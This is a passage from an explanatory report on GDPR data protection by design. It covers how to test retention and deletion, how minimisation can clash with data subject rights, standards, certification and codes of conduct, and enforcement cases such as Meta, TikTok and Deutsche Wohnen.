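A program deletes expired records every night, so they stay in the live systems for at most 24 hours. The shop keeps each backup for 35 days, and the last backup to include an expired record may run just before the deletion program does, so the record can survive for 36 days after it expires. The requirement is that every record disappears from all live systems within 24 hours of the end of its retention period, and from all backups within 36 days. If the shop restores a backup, it must run the deletion program before anyone uses the restored data, because otherwise deleted records would reappear.

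Alternatively, Hoepman suggests encrypting backups with keys tied to particular retention periods. Destroying a key makes all the data it protects unreadable at once. This would suit a shop that needs to keep backups for years, but the shop would have to make sure that no copy of the key survived.

For the acceptance test, the team creates 1,000 synthetic records for invented customers in a full copy of the system. The records cover all three kinds of data, and each contains a code that occurs nowhere else. The team places orders through the ordinary checkout, then moves the system's clock forward so that the records are past their dates. Using the checkout also sends copies to the email service and the search tool, which are the places people forget. Writing the records straight into the order database would be quicker, but it would not create those copies, so the test would not cover these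 places.

Before the deletion program runs, the team checks that it can find all 1,000 records, including in a backup, because a broken search would look like a successful deletion. After 24 hours on the system's clock, the team searches every live system, and after 36 days it restores and searches the remaining backups. If a single expired record survives, the shop fails the test. The team also creates 1,000 records that have not expired, all of which must survive. Otherwise, a program that deleted everything, including the shop's invoices, would pass. If part of the system cannot delete records, as with an archive at the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the shop finds out before it stores real customers' data there.

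Finding none of the 1,000 does not prove that the program never fails. If failures were random, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of expired records survive. In a shop with two million expired records, that could still leave almost 6,000. But deletion programs tend to fail in patterns, for instance by missing every order placed without an account. The test records should therefore vary, and include guest orders, cancelled orders, split deliveries and customers who changed their email address.

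As evidence, the shop keeps the table of retention periods with the reasons for each, the name of whoever approved it, the software version, and the test results, including failures and repairs. It also logs how many records the program deletes each night, but not whose they were, because a list of those customers would keep personal data the program is meant to delete.

The purposes, the periods and the spare month were legal judgments, while the nightly program, the codes and the places to search were engineering decisions. Two numbers, the 36 days and the 1,000 records, needed both kinds of expertise. Engineers can explain that damage to a database may go unnoticed for weeks and that only an old backup can then repair it, but whether this justifies keeping expired data for another 36 days is a legal question about necessity. Similarly, an engineer can calculate which problems a check of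 1,000 records would reveal, but someone responsible for compliance has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The test checks only whether the system does what the shop decided. The system could also have passed if the shop had stated its purpose as "improving our service" and set a retention period of ten years.

### Can a program contain the law?

The legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argued in 2014 that privacy regulation cannot be "hardcoded". They considered an extreme version of privacy by design, in which software enforces data protection law, and found too many complications for it to work. They thought it would be more productive to encourage the right mindset in the people who develop and run systems.

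Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann (2021), in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, used a prototype toy robot to study this difficulty. The robot roams a family's rooms, photographs its surroundings every few seconds and looks for children it recognises. They trace part of the difficulty to the structure of European data protection law, which usually lets an organisation process data only if it meets conditions that often require it to weigh one interest against another. They also report that nobody can yet translate the whole GDPR into a form that a computer can reason with. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, objects on principle. It holds that legal norms always need interpretation, which is what allows people to contest them, and it calls "legal by design" an oxymoron.

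These arguments establish that software cannot settle what the law requires, so passing a test cannot make processing lawful, but they aren't reasons to avoid tests. People interpreted storage limitation when they chose 25 months, and the shop's program carries out their decision. Encouraging the right mindset might have led them to a better number, but it would not have revealed that the email service still had the old orders.

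The objection does affect how the shop should build its program. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues propose "softcoding", which means keeping legal values outside the program, where people can read and change them. Their robot would look up the age at which children can consent for themselves, which they give as 15 in France and 13 in Belgium, and adjust when a family moves. The shop can keep its periods in a separate file that its lawyer can read. If the tax period falls from seven years to six, someone changes one line. But if a court decides the shop has misunderstood what an invoice must contain, changing a number won't help, and the team has to return to the first step. The file should therefore give the reason for each period and a review date, so that a customer or an authority can dispute the reasoning as well as the result.

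### Deciding what to collect

A system can delete data on time and still collect data it does not need. In 2011 the privacy engineers Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz argued that the principles of privacy by design remain vague unless engineers start from data minimisation. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), the Oxford Internet Institute's abstract of a talk on this work, describes two cases. In a system for electronic petitions, the provider sees the votes but not who cast them. In a road toll system, the operator has to know who the drivers are to bill them, so the design conceals where they drove. Both designs minimise data, but a rule such as "make users anonymous" would have suited only the petition system.

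The two cases show that minimisation can shape a whole system and that the right form depends on the system's purpose, but they don't prove that every service has an equally good solution. Still, the argument reveals a gap in the shop's test, because a shop could demand every customer's date of birth and pass by deleting it on time.

The shop can close part of that gap with another requirement. Every field in its database must appear in the table of periods with a purpose, and an automatic check blocks any new version of the software that adds a field without one. This stops a developer from adding "date of birth" because it might be useful some day. The check doesn't test whether a stated purpose is a good one, or whether a different design would need less data. The team should therefore also have to describe at least one alternative that uses less data, such as collection from a locker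 instead of home delivery, and explain why they rejected it or offered it only as an option. The talk's abstract warns against reducing privacy by design to checklists that people tick for compliance while the risks remain. A written comparison can become a formality too, but a reviewer can at least challenge its reasoning.

### When minimising data defeats people's rights

Minimisation can also cause problems even when it meets its stated goal. Veale, Binns and Ausloos (2018), in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*, describe organisations that made it hard for themselves to link data to a person, though an attacker might still be able to. The people concerned then lost their rights to see or erase the data but still faced much of the risk.

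For four weeks in late 2016, Transport for London collected more than 500 million connection requests from phones at 54 Underground stations to study how passengers moved. It replaced each phone's hardware address with a code, using a secret value that it destroyed when the trial ended. But an earlier study had found that four points in space and time could single out most people in a set of location data. When someone requested the trial data under freedom of information law, Transport for London refused because matching the data with other data might identify individuals, and concluded that "it is personal data". Yet it wrote "we consider the data to be anonymous" when explaining why it could not answer passengers' requests for their own data.

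Apple's voice assistant, Siri, raised a similar problem. Apple stored recordings for six months under a random identifier instead of the customer's name. When Veale asked for his recordings, Apple refused, saying it had not built a tool to retrieve them. The researchers were not convinced, because databases are designed to retrieve data and the recordings could contain names, relationships and a recognisable voice.

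Both cases show that a team can meet a minimisation requirement and, without noticing, make another duty impossible to fulfil. They predate the GDPR's application and involve unusually revealing data, and they do not show that minimisation generally harms people's rights. Truly aggregated passenger counts, for example, would contain no personal data to request.

The shop can look for such conflicts by testing both duties on the same design. Some of its synthetic customers ask for a copy of their data, and the shop must return everything it holds on them and nothing about anyone else. Others ask for erasure. If the shop has replaced names with codes in its sales statistics and deleted the key, it may be unable to fulfil a request for a copy. It could instead keep the key under strict control, or reduce the statistics to totals that describe no individual. Veale and colleagues suggest separate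 systems for answering requests, but acknowledge that a central list linking codes to people would attract attackers. Where a conflict remains, they want the organisation to state the trade-off openly in its impact assessment.

A retention period can also be too short. In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's 2009 *Rijkeboer* judgment, a Dutch citizen asked Rotterdam's authorities which organisations had received his data. They could tell him only about the previous year because they deleted older disclosure records, though they kept the underlying data for longer. The court held that keeping the records for only one year was not a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. Under the GDPR's preamble, however, organisations should not keep personal data solely to be able to answer possible requests. The shop should therefore also set a retention period for its record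 of who received customers' data. Keeping that record for as long as the order itself would avoid the imbalance in *Rijkeboer*.

All these tests depend on personal data being in records that someone can find. Bellemans and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers employees' questions and invents a false statement about one of them. The company has no stored record to correct or delete, and removing one answer does not stop the chatbot from generating a similar one later. Developers generally cannot selectively remove personal data that a model learned in training, and a company that rents the model from another firm cannot retrain it. The company would learn little from searching for seeded records, so it would have to test the model's output.

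## Using standards, certificates and codes of conduct under data protection law

An organisation that sets its own retention periods and tests, like the online shop, also has to defend them on its own. It would be easier to adopt ones that experts or a regulator had already approved, and data protection law offers three possible sources. Technical standards set out requirements that experts have agreed on. A certificate confirms, after an audit, that an organisation's processing meets criteria a regulator has approved. A code of conduct is a set of rules that an industry association writes for its own sector and a regulator approves.

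| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Who checks | When the first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 17529, a European standard | Manufacturers and service providers | The manufacturer itself | May 2022 |
| ISO 31700-1, an international standard | Makers of consumer goods and services | The organisation or an outside assessor | January 2023 |
| Certificate under Article 42 GDPR | Controllers and processors | An accredited certification body or the authority | 2022 (first schemes) |
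| Code of conduct under Article 40 GDPR | Companies in one sector | Usually an accredited monitoring body | May 2021 (first transnational code) |

Under the GDPR, standards, certificates and codes of conduct do not give a presumption of conformity. Article 25(3) lets an organisation use an approved certificate "as an element to demonstrate compliance". Article 24 gives codes of conduct the same weight for a controller's duties in general, and neither article mentions standards. If a toymaker has followed the harmonised standard, the authority has to prove the toy unsafe, whereas a certified hospital still has to show that its own measures work, using the certificate as part of its evidence. If the authority finds a breach anyway, it must take the certificate or code into account when it decides on a fine, but the GDPR does not say how much this should affect the decision.

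### A standard for the manufacturers Article 25 leaves out

In 2015, before the EU had adopted the GDPR, the Commission asked for a European standard on privacy in product design (request *M/530*, listed in iTeh's catalogue). CEN and CENELEC published the standard, EN 17529, in 2022. The request focused on the security industry, but the drafters made the text general enough for other sectors.

In its opening pages, *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (SIST, 2022), the Slovenian edition of the standard, acknowledges that manufacturers "do not have an obligation under the GDPR" and suggests that following the standard will give them a competitive edge. The standard is therefore a voluntary substitute for the duty on producers that regulators asked for in 2009.

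A manufacturer starts by dividing its product into parts. The standard distinguishes ten kinds, including physical components, the operating system, storage and the user interface, and an annex shows which requirements apply to each. The manufacturer then works out its "level of achievement" and signs a declaration for the companies that will build the part into larger systems. Nobody else has to check the declaration, although one of the standard's principles is that data protection by design should be "subject to independent verification".

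Some of the requirements concern the development process, from leadership to evaluation. Others concern the product and come under 16 headings, such as access, erasure, data minimisation and storage limitation. The drafters identified these product requirements by asking which of the controller's legal obligations need a function in the product. For example, a hospital can't delete patients' files on time if its software has no way of deleting them. One heading, "Configurable children age threshold", reflects the same idea as the toy robot's feature of looking up each country's age of consent.

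These properties of a product are capabilities rather than results. For example, software that can delete a file after two years can also keep it for fifty. The manufacturer could hardly promise more, because it doesn't know what its customers will use the data for. A hospital comparing records systems could reasonably ask suppliers for an EN 17529 declaration, but it would still have to choose the settings and test them.

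The drafters also had trouble with principles that do not correspond to a function. In their 2020 draft, the heading "Fairness" covered only two items, both about the user's age. The published version renames it "Consent and Children", which is more accurate but leaves fairness without a heading. The draft also required default settings to be secure and privacy-aware ("shall"), whereas the final text only recommends this ("should").

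EN 17529 is under revision. According to *Data protection and privacy by design and by default*, a project description from the German standards body DIN, work began in April 2026, and the new version should become the basis for a certification scheme specifically for Article 25. Eight years after the article took effect, the standard and certification for it are therefore still not linked.

### What a typical ISO clause demands

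ISO 31700-1 is the international standard on privacy by design for consumer products. Michelakaki and Barros Vale say it has 30 requirements, though the contents pages of ISO's *Consumer protection* (2023) list 27 clauses headed "Requirement". An explanation and non-binding guidance follow each requirement.

The committee's earlier draft, ISO's *Consumer protection* (2021), shows what such clauses are like, although the wording could still change before publication. One clause requires the organisation to assign roles, including one person or group with oversight of the product's whole life. Another requires it to "determine consumer needs and expectations" about the use of their data. An auditor could check both by asking for an organisation chart and a record of customer interviews, but would learn nothing about the product from either. A clause on privacy settings comes closer to a requirement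 on the product, because the design must take account of people's differing abilities and disabilities, but it sets no minimum level of usability.

The draft addresses data minimisation in its guidance, under which a product "should" use only the minimum information required, for instance to meet "identified business purposes". The company identifies those purposes, so this leaves the same gap as Article 25. The published standard also excludes more specific answers from its scope, prescribing neither a method for designing privacy controls nor a technology for operating them.

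So ISO 31700-1 mostly specifies a process. An assessor could confirm that the online shop had assessed its risks, chosen its controls and planned its tests, even if the shop had decided to keep every order for ten years. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because the standard has to cover fridges, doorbells and phone apps, and no single retention period would suit them all. A company that has never considered what happens to data on a discarded doorbell would also benefit from being made to consider it. But a process standard has no equivalent to the fixed-size cylinder that the toy standard gives the laboratory.

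BSI, the British standards body, sells the ISO standard. According to its *BS ISO 31700-1:2023 Consumer protection*, organisations that follow the standard can demonstrate that they have taken "all reasonable steps" to comply with privacy law. Michelakaki and Barros Vale quote a more cautious view, that conforming to the standard does not mean complying with the GDPR, or vice versa. The cautious view fits the law better, because a company can follow every step of a process and still collect data it doesn't need.

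### Certificates and their limits

To create a certification scheme, its owner writes criteria and submits them to a national data protection authority. The EDPB gives an opinion before the authority approves them. If the EDPB itself approves criteria for use across the EU, the result is a European Data Protection Seal. An organisation then applies to an accredited certification body, or to the authority if it issues certificates itself, and has its processing audited. Under Article 42, a certificate lasts at most three years, and the body or authority must withdraw it if the organisation no longer meets the criteria. Authorities can also fine a certification body that neglects its duties up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

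The first certification schemes took nearly four years to reach the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). EFDPO's *EDPB adopts first opinion on certification criteria* (2022) reprints the Board's February 2022 announcement about GDPR-CARPA, a scheme owned by Luxembourg's data protection authority. Europrivacy, whose owner is also in Luxembourg, became the first European data protection seal in October 2022.

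In August 2026, the EDPB's official register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 14 entries for schemes from ten owners. Several are newer versions or extensions of others. Three owners have a European seal, and the remaining schemes are national. The register doesn't list the organisations certified under these schemes, so it can't be used to measure uptake.

A certificate's meaning also depends on its scope. GDPR-CARPA excludes processing aimed specifically at children under 16, and it excludes organisations that have not officially appointed a data protection officer. EuroPriSe certifies only processors, and AUDITOR mainly certifies cloud companies acting as processors. A processor's certificate may help a hospital choose a supplier, but it doesn't cover the hospital's own decisions about what data to collect and who may see it.

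### The cloud industry's code

Codes of conduct reached approval slightly sooner. The EU Cloud Code of Conduct received approval in May 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect, and SCOPE Europe's *EU Cloud Code of Conduct* describes it as the first transnational code. By the end of 2025, the code covered more than 1,750 services, according to EU Cloud CoC's *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025*. The number of companies is smaller because one company can register many services. EU Cloud CoC's *List of adherent services*, for example, has separate entries for SAP's purchasing platform and its business network.

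A cloud company first declares that a service follows the code. The monitoring body then examines evidence, and may rely partly on audits by others, before adding the service to the public list. A verification lasts a year. For example, SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026) for a compliance tool from the software company EQS Group runs from August 2026 to August 2027. If a company breaks the code, the GDPR requires the monitoring body to take action, such as suspending or excluding the company, and to inform the authority. A monitoring body that fails to act can be fined on the same scale as a certification body.

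The EDPB's official register, *Codes of conduct*, lists SCOPE Europe as both the owner of the code and its monitoring body. The GDPR allows this if the body can satisfy the authority that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. The rival code from CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers, uses three outside auditors instead. But CISPE also lets companies assess themselves and appear on its register as "candidates" for up to 12 months, so customers have to check whether a listed company is a candidate.

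The French authority, CNIL, approved at least one other transnational code in September 2024, for companies that provide services in clinical research. Most codes are national. The map in CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026) includes codes for advertising, insurance, notaries and temporary employment, and Denmark has one for parish councils.

A code can be more specific than a general standard because it covers only one sector. Germany's credit agencies have a code on how long they may store people's data, which is the kind of decision the online shop had to make for itself. When a court released someone from their remaining debts, an earlier version of the code let agencies keep a record of this for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted that information after six months. In December 2023, in cases involving the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that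 agencies could not keep the information for longer than the public register did, even though the authority had approved the code.

### Why uptake has been limited

Slow approval is the best documented explanation for the limited use of codes of conduct and certification. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) lists lengthy approval among the main factors holding back codes. Businesses also told the Commission that certification was not widely used because developing a scheme was slow and complex. Some delays arose because authorities were discussing the same issues while writing guidelines. The Commission asked for clear timelines and more help from the authorities. Companies that develop codes have an interest in blaming regulators, but the dates also show that approval was slow.

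Delay is a better explanation for the small number of schemes than for whether organisations join them. The cloud code attracted a large number of services within five years, probably because cloud companies have many business customers. The GDPR lets a processor use a code or certificate to help show controllers that it offers sufficient guarantees, so a cloud company can go through one verification and show the result to thousands of these customers. The online shop has less to gain, since few shoppers ask about certification before they buy. As a result, the most successful code covers cloud companies as processors, while Article 25 binds their customers as controllers.

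The weak legal benefit probably matters most to organisations like the shop, which would pay for an audit and still have to prove their compliance if an authority investigated. In April 2026 the EDPB adopted an opinion on Europrivacy as a tool for transferring data outside the EU (listed in EDPB's *Certification*). A certified company abroad that also makes binding commitments can use the seal as a legal basis for receiving personal data from Europe. If companies have avoided certification because it brings too little legal benefit, this version should attract more of them, so its uptake can test that explanation.

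Cost is another plausible reason, particularly for small organisations, because both the audit and the preparation recur. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the weak benefit, though, since a company will pay for an expensive audit if it gets enough in return. Process standards add to the problem because they are general. A team that buys ISO 31700-1 gets a sensible order of work but still needs lawyers and engineers to choose the retention periods.

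Even high uptake would not show that these instruments improve compliance. The 1,750 cloud services have accepted regular checks, which is of some value to their customers, but companies that volunteer for checks may already have been more careful. A fair study would compare similar companies with and without a certificate, using a measure such as confirmed breaches or the results of unannounced tests, ideally from before and after certification.

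## Checking a design against what regulators and courts have penalised

Unlike standards, enforcement decisions give a team descriptions of real systems that an authority or court judged inadequate. In a study for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, Michelakaki and Barros Vale found more than 150 decisions by European authorities that mentioned Article 25. They selected the 92 cases they considered most important, made up of 82 decisions by authorities and 10 court rulings, all from before March 2023. Because of this selection, the study shows what authorities have objected to but not how common each fault is.

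Many of the penalised faults are ordinary. An Italian health authority had to pay €70,000 because its staff could open the records of patients they were not treating, a weakness much like the one at the Finnish hospital in *I v. Finland*. A Finnish publisher was fined €85,000 after a technical error left some people's requests for their data unanswered for seven months. A Polish district court had to pay about €2,150 after a probation officer lost an unencrypted USB stick with data on 400 people.

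### What the fines add up to

The fines in the study's table total roughly €772 million, and four Irish decisions account for €670 million of that. Nearly all of the Irish total comes from two decisions against Meta, one for €405 million over Instagram and one for €265 million over Facebook. Ireland decides many of the largest cases because the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead, and several big technology companies have theirs in Dublin.

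These figures overstate the fines for breaching Article 25, because the table counts whole fines, including the parts for breaches of other articles. All of the Facebook fine was for Article 25, but only €75 million of the Instagram fine was. The two fines therefore include €340 million for Article 25, about half their combined total.

Breaches of Article 25 also fall in the lower of the GDPR's two tiers of fines. Under Article 83(4), the maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice as high for breaches of the basic principles in Article 5, such as data minimisation. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could still be fined up to €2 billion under the lower tier. But the difference gives an authority that finds both kinds of breach in one system a reason to base its case on Article 5.

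That may help explain a complaint from inside the authorities. TU Darmstadt's *Article 25 GDPR and PETs*, the abstract of a keynote given from a regulator's perspective, states that very few decisions are based on Article 25 compared with other GDPR requirements. It adds that the low number does not mean organisations comply, and that both authorities and controllers find the article difficult to apply. The 150 decisions are consistent with this, because a decision can mention Article 25 while resting mainly on other grounds.

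Fines under the GDPR as a whole had reached about €6.11 billion by 2026, according to CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026). The largest, €1.2 billion against Meta, was for transferring data abroad. Such totals include fines that may be overturned on appeal. In March 2026, for example, a Luxembourg court set aside a €746 million fine against Amazon and sent the case back to the authority.

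### Instagram's public accounts

Instagram let users aged 13 to 17 switch to a "business account", which could show their phone number or email address to anyone. Until 2019 they could not opt out of showing these details. Instagram also made children's accounts public by default. The Irish Data Protection Commission began its investigation in September 2020, according to its *Inquiry concerning the processing of personal data relating to child users*.

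According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, the Irish authority found that Meta's safeguards, such as limits on direct messages to minors, dealt with problems after they arose instead of preventing them. Nothing restricted who could see or use children's contact details, and the app encouraged children to switch accounts without making clear that this would make their details public. The authority treated risk as the possibility of harm, so it did not need to show that a stranger had contacted a particular child.

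Meta said the purpose of the processing was to provide the service, which the authority considered too open-ended to justify the default. The authority looked instead at what users needed to do, and pointed out that they can find and connect with others on Instagram without making their own posts public.

In September 2022 the authority reprimanded Meta, fined it a total of €405 million and ordered it to take specified remedial actions. Six other authorities had objected to the draft decision, and the EDPB required the authority to add a finding that Meta had no valid legal basis for some of the processing.

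A team can turn this case into a short test by registering as a 13-year-old, changing no settings, and viewing the profile from a browser that is not logged in. The team then switches to each other type of account the service offers and checks the profile again. If a phone number or a post appears in any of these checks, the design has the fault for which the authority penalised Instagram.

### A token with too many permissions

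The second case against Meta began with an unintended interaction between three Facebook features. "View As" let users see their own page as another person would see it. "Happy Birthday Composer" let people write birthday greetings, and in July 2017 Facebook added a new video uploader. When someone used all three together, the uploader generated a user token for the person they were viewing the page as. A user token is a code the platform uses to identify a person and determine what they may access. This one gave full access to that person's profile.

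An attacker could then use the token to do the same from the other person's account, and so move from profile to profile. Between 14 and 28 September 2018, attackers used scripts to do this and gained access to about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. The profiles contained details such as religion, workplace and date of birth (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2024). Facebook's security staff noticed an unusual rise in video uploads and soon removed the function.

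In its December 2024 decision, *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*, the Irish Data Protection Commission found two faults in Meta's design. It fined Meta €130 million under Article 25(1) for not taking appropriate measures to secure the processing against attack. It fined Meta another €110 million under Article 25(2), which covers defaults, because the tokens gave broader access than their task required. Fines for an incomplete breach notification and poor records brought the total to €251 million. The regulator also reprimanded Meta but did not order any change to the system, since Meta had removed the faulty function six years earlier.

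The finding on defaults matters to engineers because it extends "by default" from the choices on a screen to the permissions that one part of a system gives another. No user ever saw a setting for these tokens. In its summary, the authority says Meta could have used "alternative and more appropriate measures" but does not name them.

Testing each feature separately would probably have missed this fault, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A platform with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Limiting each token's permissions when the system creates it is more realistic. If the uploader's token had allowed only video uploads, the same mistake would have exposed far less.

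### An archive that could not delete

The German property company Deutsche Wohnen kept tenants' documents, including salary statements, bank statements and health insurance data, in an archive with no function for deleting those it no longer needed. Berlin's data protection authority had warned the company about the archive, without success, according to the authority's press release, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (BlnBDI, 2026). In October 2019 the authority fined the company €14.5 million for breaches of Articles 5 and 25. It objected to the lack of a deletion function and to the company storing data without checking whether this was permitted or necessary.

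The company challenged the fine, and the case went to the EU Court of Justice. In December 2023 the court ruled that authorities can fine a company directly, without proving that one of its managers breached a duty. It also ruled that they can do so only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The authority stresses the first point, and the company's lawyers stress the second.

On 9 June 2026 the Berlin Regional Court cut the fine by about 94%, to €900,000. It found that the company had breached the principles of data minimisation and storage limitation, and that protecting former tenants' data better and deleting them on time would have been reasonable and technically possible. Neither side's account makes clear whether the court upheld the separate finding under Article 25. MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026) reported that both sides could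 still appeal.

Latham & Watkins, Deutsche Wohnen's law firm, explains why the court reduced the fine in *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026). By May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, the company had spent more than €4 million on replacing the archive. The court accepted that the change was extremely complex, though it thought a project that began in 2016 could have finished sooner. No outsider had gained access to the data. Lauwereys reports in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* (2026) that the court also gave the company credit for cooperating and working on a technical solution.

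The law firm mentions another difficulty familiar to many companies. Tax authorities and auditors require companies to keep some documents in a form that nobody can alter, but the data protection authority wanted the company to be able to delete those same documents early. The online shop with three retention periods avoids most of this conflict by keeping invoices in a separate archive from the start. Separating them later, when the archive already holds years of documents, is much more work.

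### TikTok and the missing evidence

TikTok did not allow children under 13, but its age check was easy to get around. It made accounts public by default for users aged 13 to 17. EFDPO's *Following EDPB Decision, TikTok ordered to eliminate unfair design practices concerning children*, which reprints the EDPB's announcement, describes two pop-ups that steered these users towards less private choices. The first appeared at registration, and a child who pressed "Skip" got a public account. The second appeared before a child published a video, and its button for posting stood out more than the one for cancelling.

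The Irish authority prepared a draft decision in September 2022. The Italian authority and two German ones objected, according to the law firm Noerr, and the Italians criticised the way TikTok checked for children under 13. The EDPB had to settle the dispute, and in August 2023 it found the pop-ups unfair. It also had "serious doubts" about whether the age checks worked, because children could easily get past the initial check and TikTok did not look for underage users systematically enough afterwards. But it concluded that it could not decide whether TikTok had breached Article 25(1) during the period in question, the second half of 2020, because it lacked information, particularly about the state of the art in age verification at that time.

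In its final decision, the Irish authority imposed fines of €345 million for other breaches, issued a reprimand and ordered that the processing be brought into compliance, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary. The Board also required the authority to record the doubts about age checks.

This outcome shows that "state of the art" is hard to apply, even for the body that wrote the guidance on it. To find a breach, the EDPB would have had to know which age checks were on the market in 2020, how often they failed and whether they would have worked for a service with millions of young users. It lacked this evidence, which benefited TikTok. A company cannot count on the same result, because a later authority may have better evidence and some proceedings require the company to supply it.

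### Who has to prove that the measures were adequate

In July 2019 Bulgarian media reported that attackers had broken into the computer system of the National Revenue Agency and published the data of more than 6 million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail or kidnap her. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, the Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) how to judge such a case. The CJEU answered in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21.

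The court ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate. The GDPR sets up "a risk management system" and does not claim to eliminate all risk. If every breach counted as proof, a controller that had suffered one could never show that its measures were appropriate, and its duty to show this would make no sense.

But the court also placed the burden of proof on the controller, so the agency had to show that its security was appropriate. The woman did not have to identify what was wrong with it, which she could hardly have known. The agency also could not escape liability merely because the attackers were outsiders.

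National courts must examine the measures in two stages. They first identify the risks of the processing and how likely and severe they are, then assess whether the measures suited those risks. The court must look at what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice, and a statement of what the organisation intended is not enough.

An earlier Polish case described by Michelakaki and Barros Vale shows how an organisation can fail at the second stage. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a waste management company's list of addresses where people were in quarantine reached people who should not have seen it. The company had alarms, encryption, staff training and confidentiality agreements. The authority found these measures too general because they did not address the risk that an employee authorised to see the list would leave a printout on a desk or share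 a photo of it.

The CJEU also held that a national court need not always order an expert's report, for example if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures. But a national court may not treat a favourable report as automatic proof that the measures were appropriate. The same reasoning would apply to a certificate or a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission. Both are useful evidence, but a judge can still ask whether they covered the relevant risk.

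The court interpreted Articles 24 (a controller's general responsibility) and 32 (security) in a claim for compensation, so the ruling does not directly concern Article 25 or fines. But Article 25 lists nearly the same factors, and the court described the burden of proof as a rule of general application. If the EDPB had applied such a rule to TikTok four months earlier, the gap in the evidence might have counted against the company. The court did not decide the harder question of whether such a gap should count against a company in a case about a fine, where the authority is making the accusation.

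### Specific checks from general duties

On 1 August 2018, someone published an advertisement on the Romanian online marketplace publi24.ro that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, the marketplace's owner, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a second court reversed the decision on the grounds that Russmedia merely hosted what its users wrote.

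The CJEU disagreed in December 2025 (case C-492/23), holding that Russmedia was itself a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let the company copy, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes. The EU law exemption that protects hosting services from liability did not help Russmedia, because it cannot limit duties under the GDPR. Lawyers had previously disagreed about this (Wahl, 2026, *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces*).

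The court then listed what such a marketplace must do, as the CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), its press release, sets out. Before publishing an advertisement, the operator has to:

- identify whether it contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life;
- check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe;
- if not, refuse to publish it unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception in the GDPR applies.

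The operator must also take security measures to stop other websites from copying such advertisements unlawfully.

None of these steps appears in Article 25 or in the other articles the court relied on. Critics on LexBlog object that the court called Russmedia a controller and then very quickly derived "highly specific" screening duties from general principles. The court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had considered the company only a processor of the sensitive data in the advertisements. The critics are right that an engineer could not have found these steps in the statute, but the harm was foreseeable on a site that accepted anonymous advertisements, and removing this one after an hour was too late.

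This ruling is unusually specific, but it does not set the hardest number, which is the acceptable error rate for screening software. Suppose a marketplace receives 100,000 advertisements a day, of which 100 contain sensitive data. Software that recognises 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss five and hold back 999 that contain no sensitive data. Stricter settings would miss fewer but delay more, and the court did not say which balance is acceptable. Woods adds that it is unclear how thoroughly an operator must verify identity, or which measures against copying would be enough, though the judgment does not make operators liable for every copy.

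The ruling concerns sensitive data on a marketplace with broad rights over its users' content, so it may not apply to every website. However, a service that resembles Russmedia now has a known legal fault in its design if it checks content only after a complaint.

### When an authority names the measure

Authorities are usually reluctant to name the right measure, but some have done so, mostly in cases about security. The Warsaw University of Technology stored passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that are meant to be impossible to reverse. It used MD5, an old method, without adding a random value to each password, so two people with the same password had the same hash, and an attacker could compare the hashes with a list prepared in advance. The Polish authority said the university should have added the random values, and fined it about €9,900.

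The €265 million Facebook decision concerned a feature that let people look for friends by entering a phone number or an email address. Others abused it by entering large quantities of random phone numbers to find out who owned them. Data on 533 million users later appeared online. Meta was penalised even though it had limited how many searches an account could make and had a team working against such abuse, which it described as industry best practice.

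According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, the Irish authority considered this insufficient for a service of that size and suggested measures Meta could have taken. A search could have returned several similar profiles instead of the exact match, making it harder to connect a number with its owner. Meta could also have detected automated searches. The authority offered these as examples, so another company could not treat them as an approved list. But anyone building a similar search function should expect to explain why it returns exact matches.

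Both authorities had the advantage of hindsight. After an attack, investigators know which weakness the attackers used and can work out what would have stopped them. Before an attack, a team has to choose among many possible weaknesses, and an authority that recommended a measure would share some of the blame if it failed. A team will therefore find more specific advice in decisions about systems that have failed than in general guidance, provided its own system works in a similar way.

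### Acting before anyone is harmed

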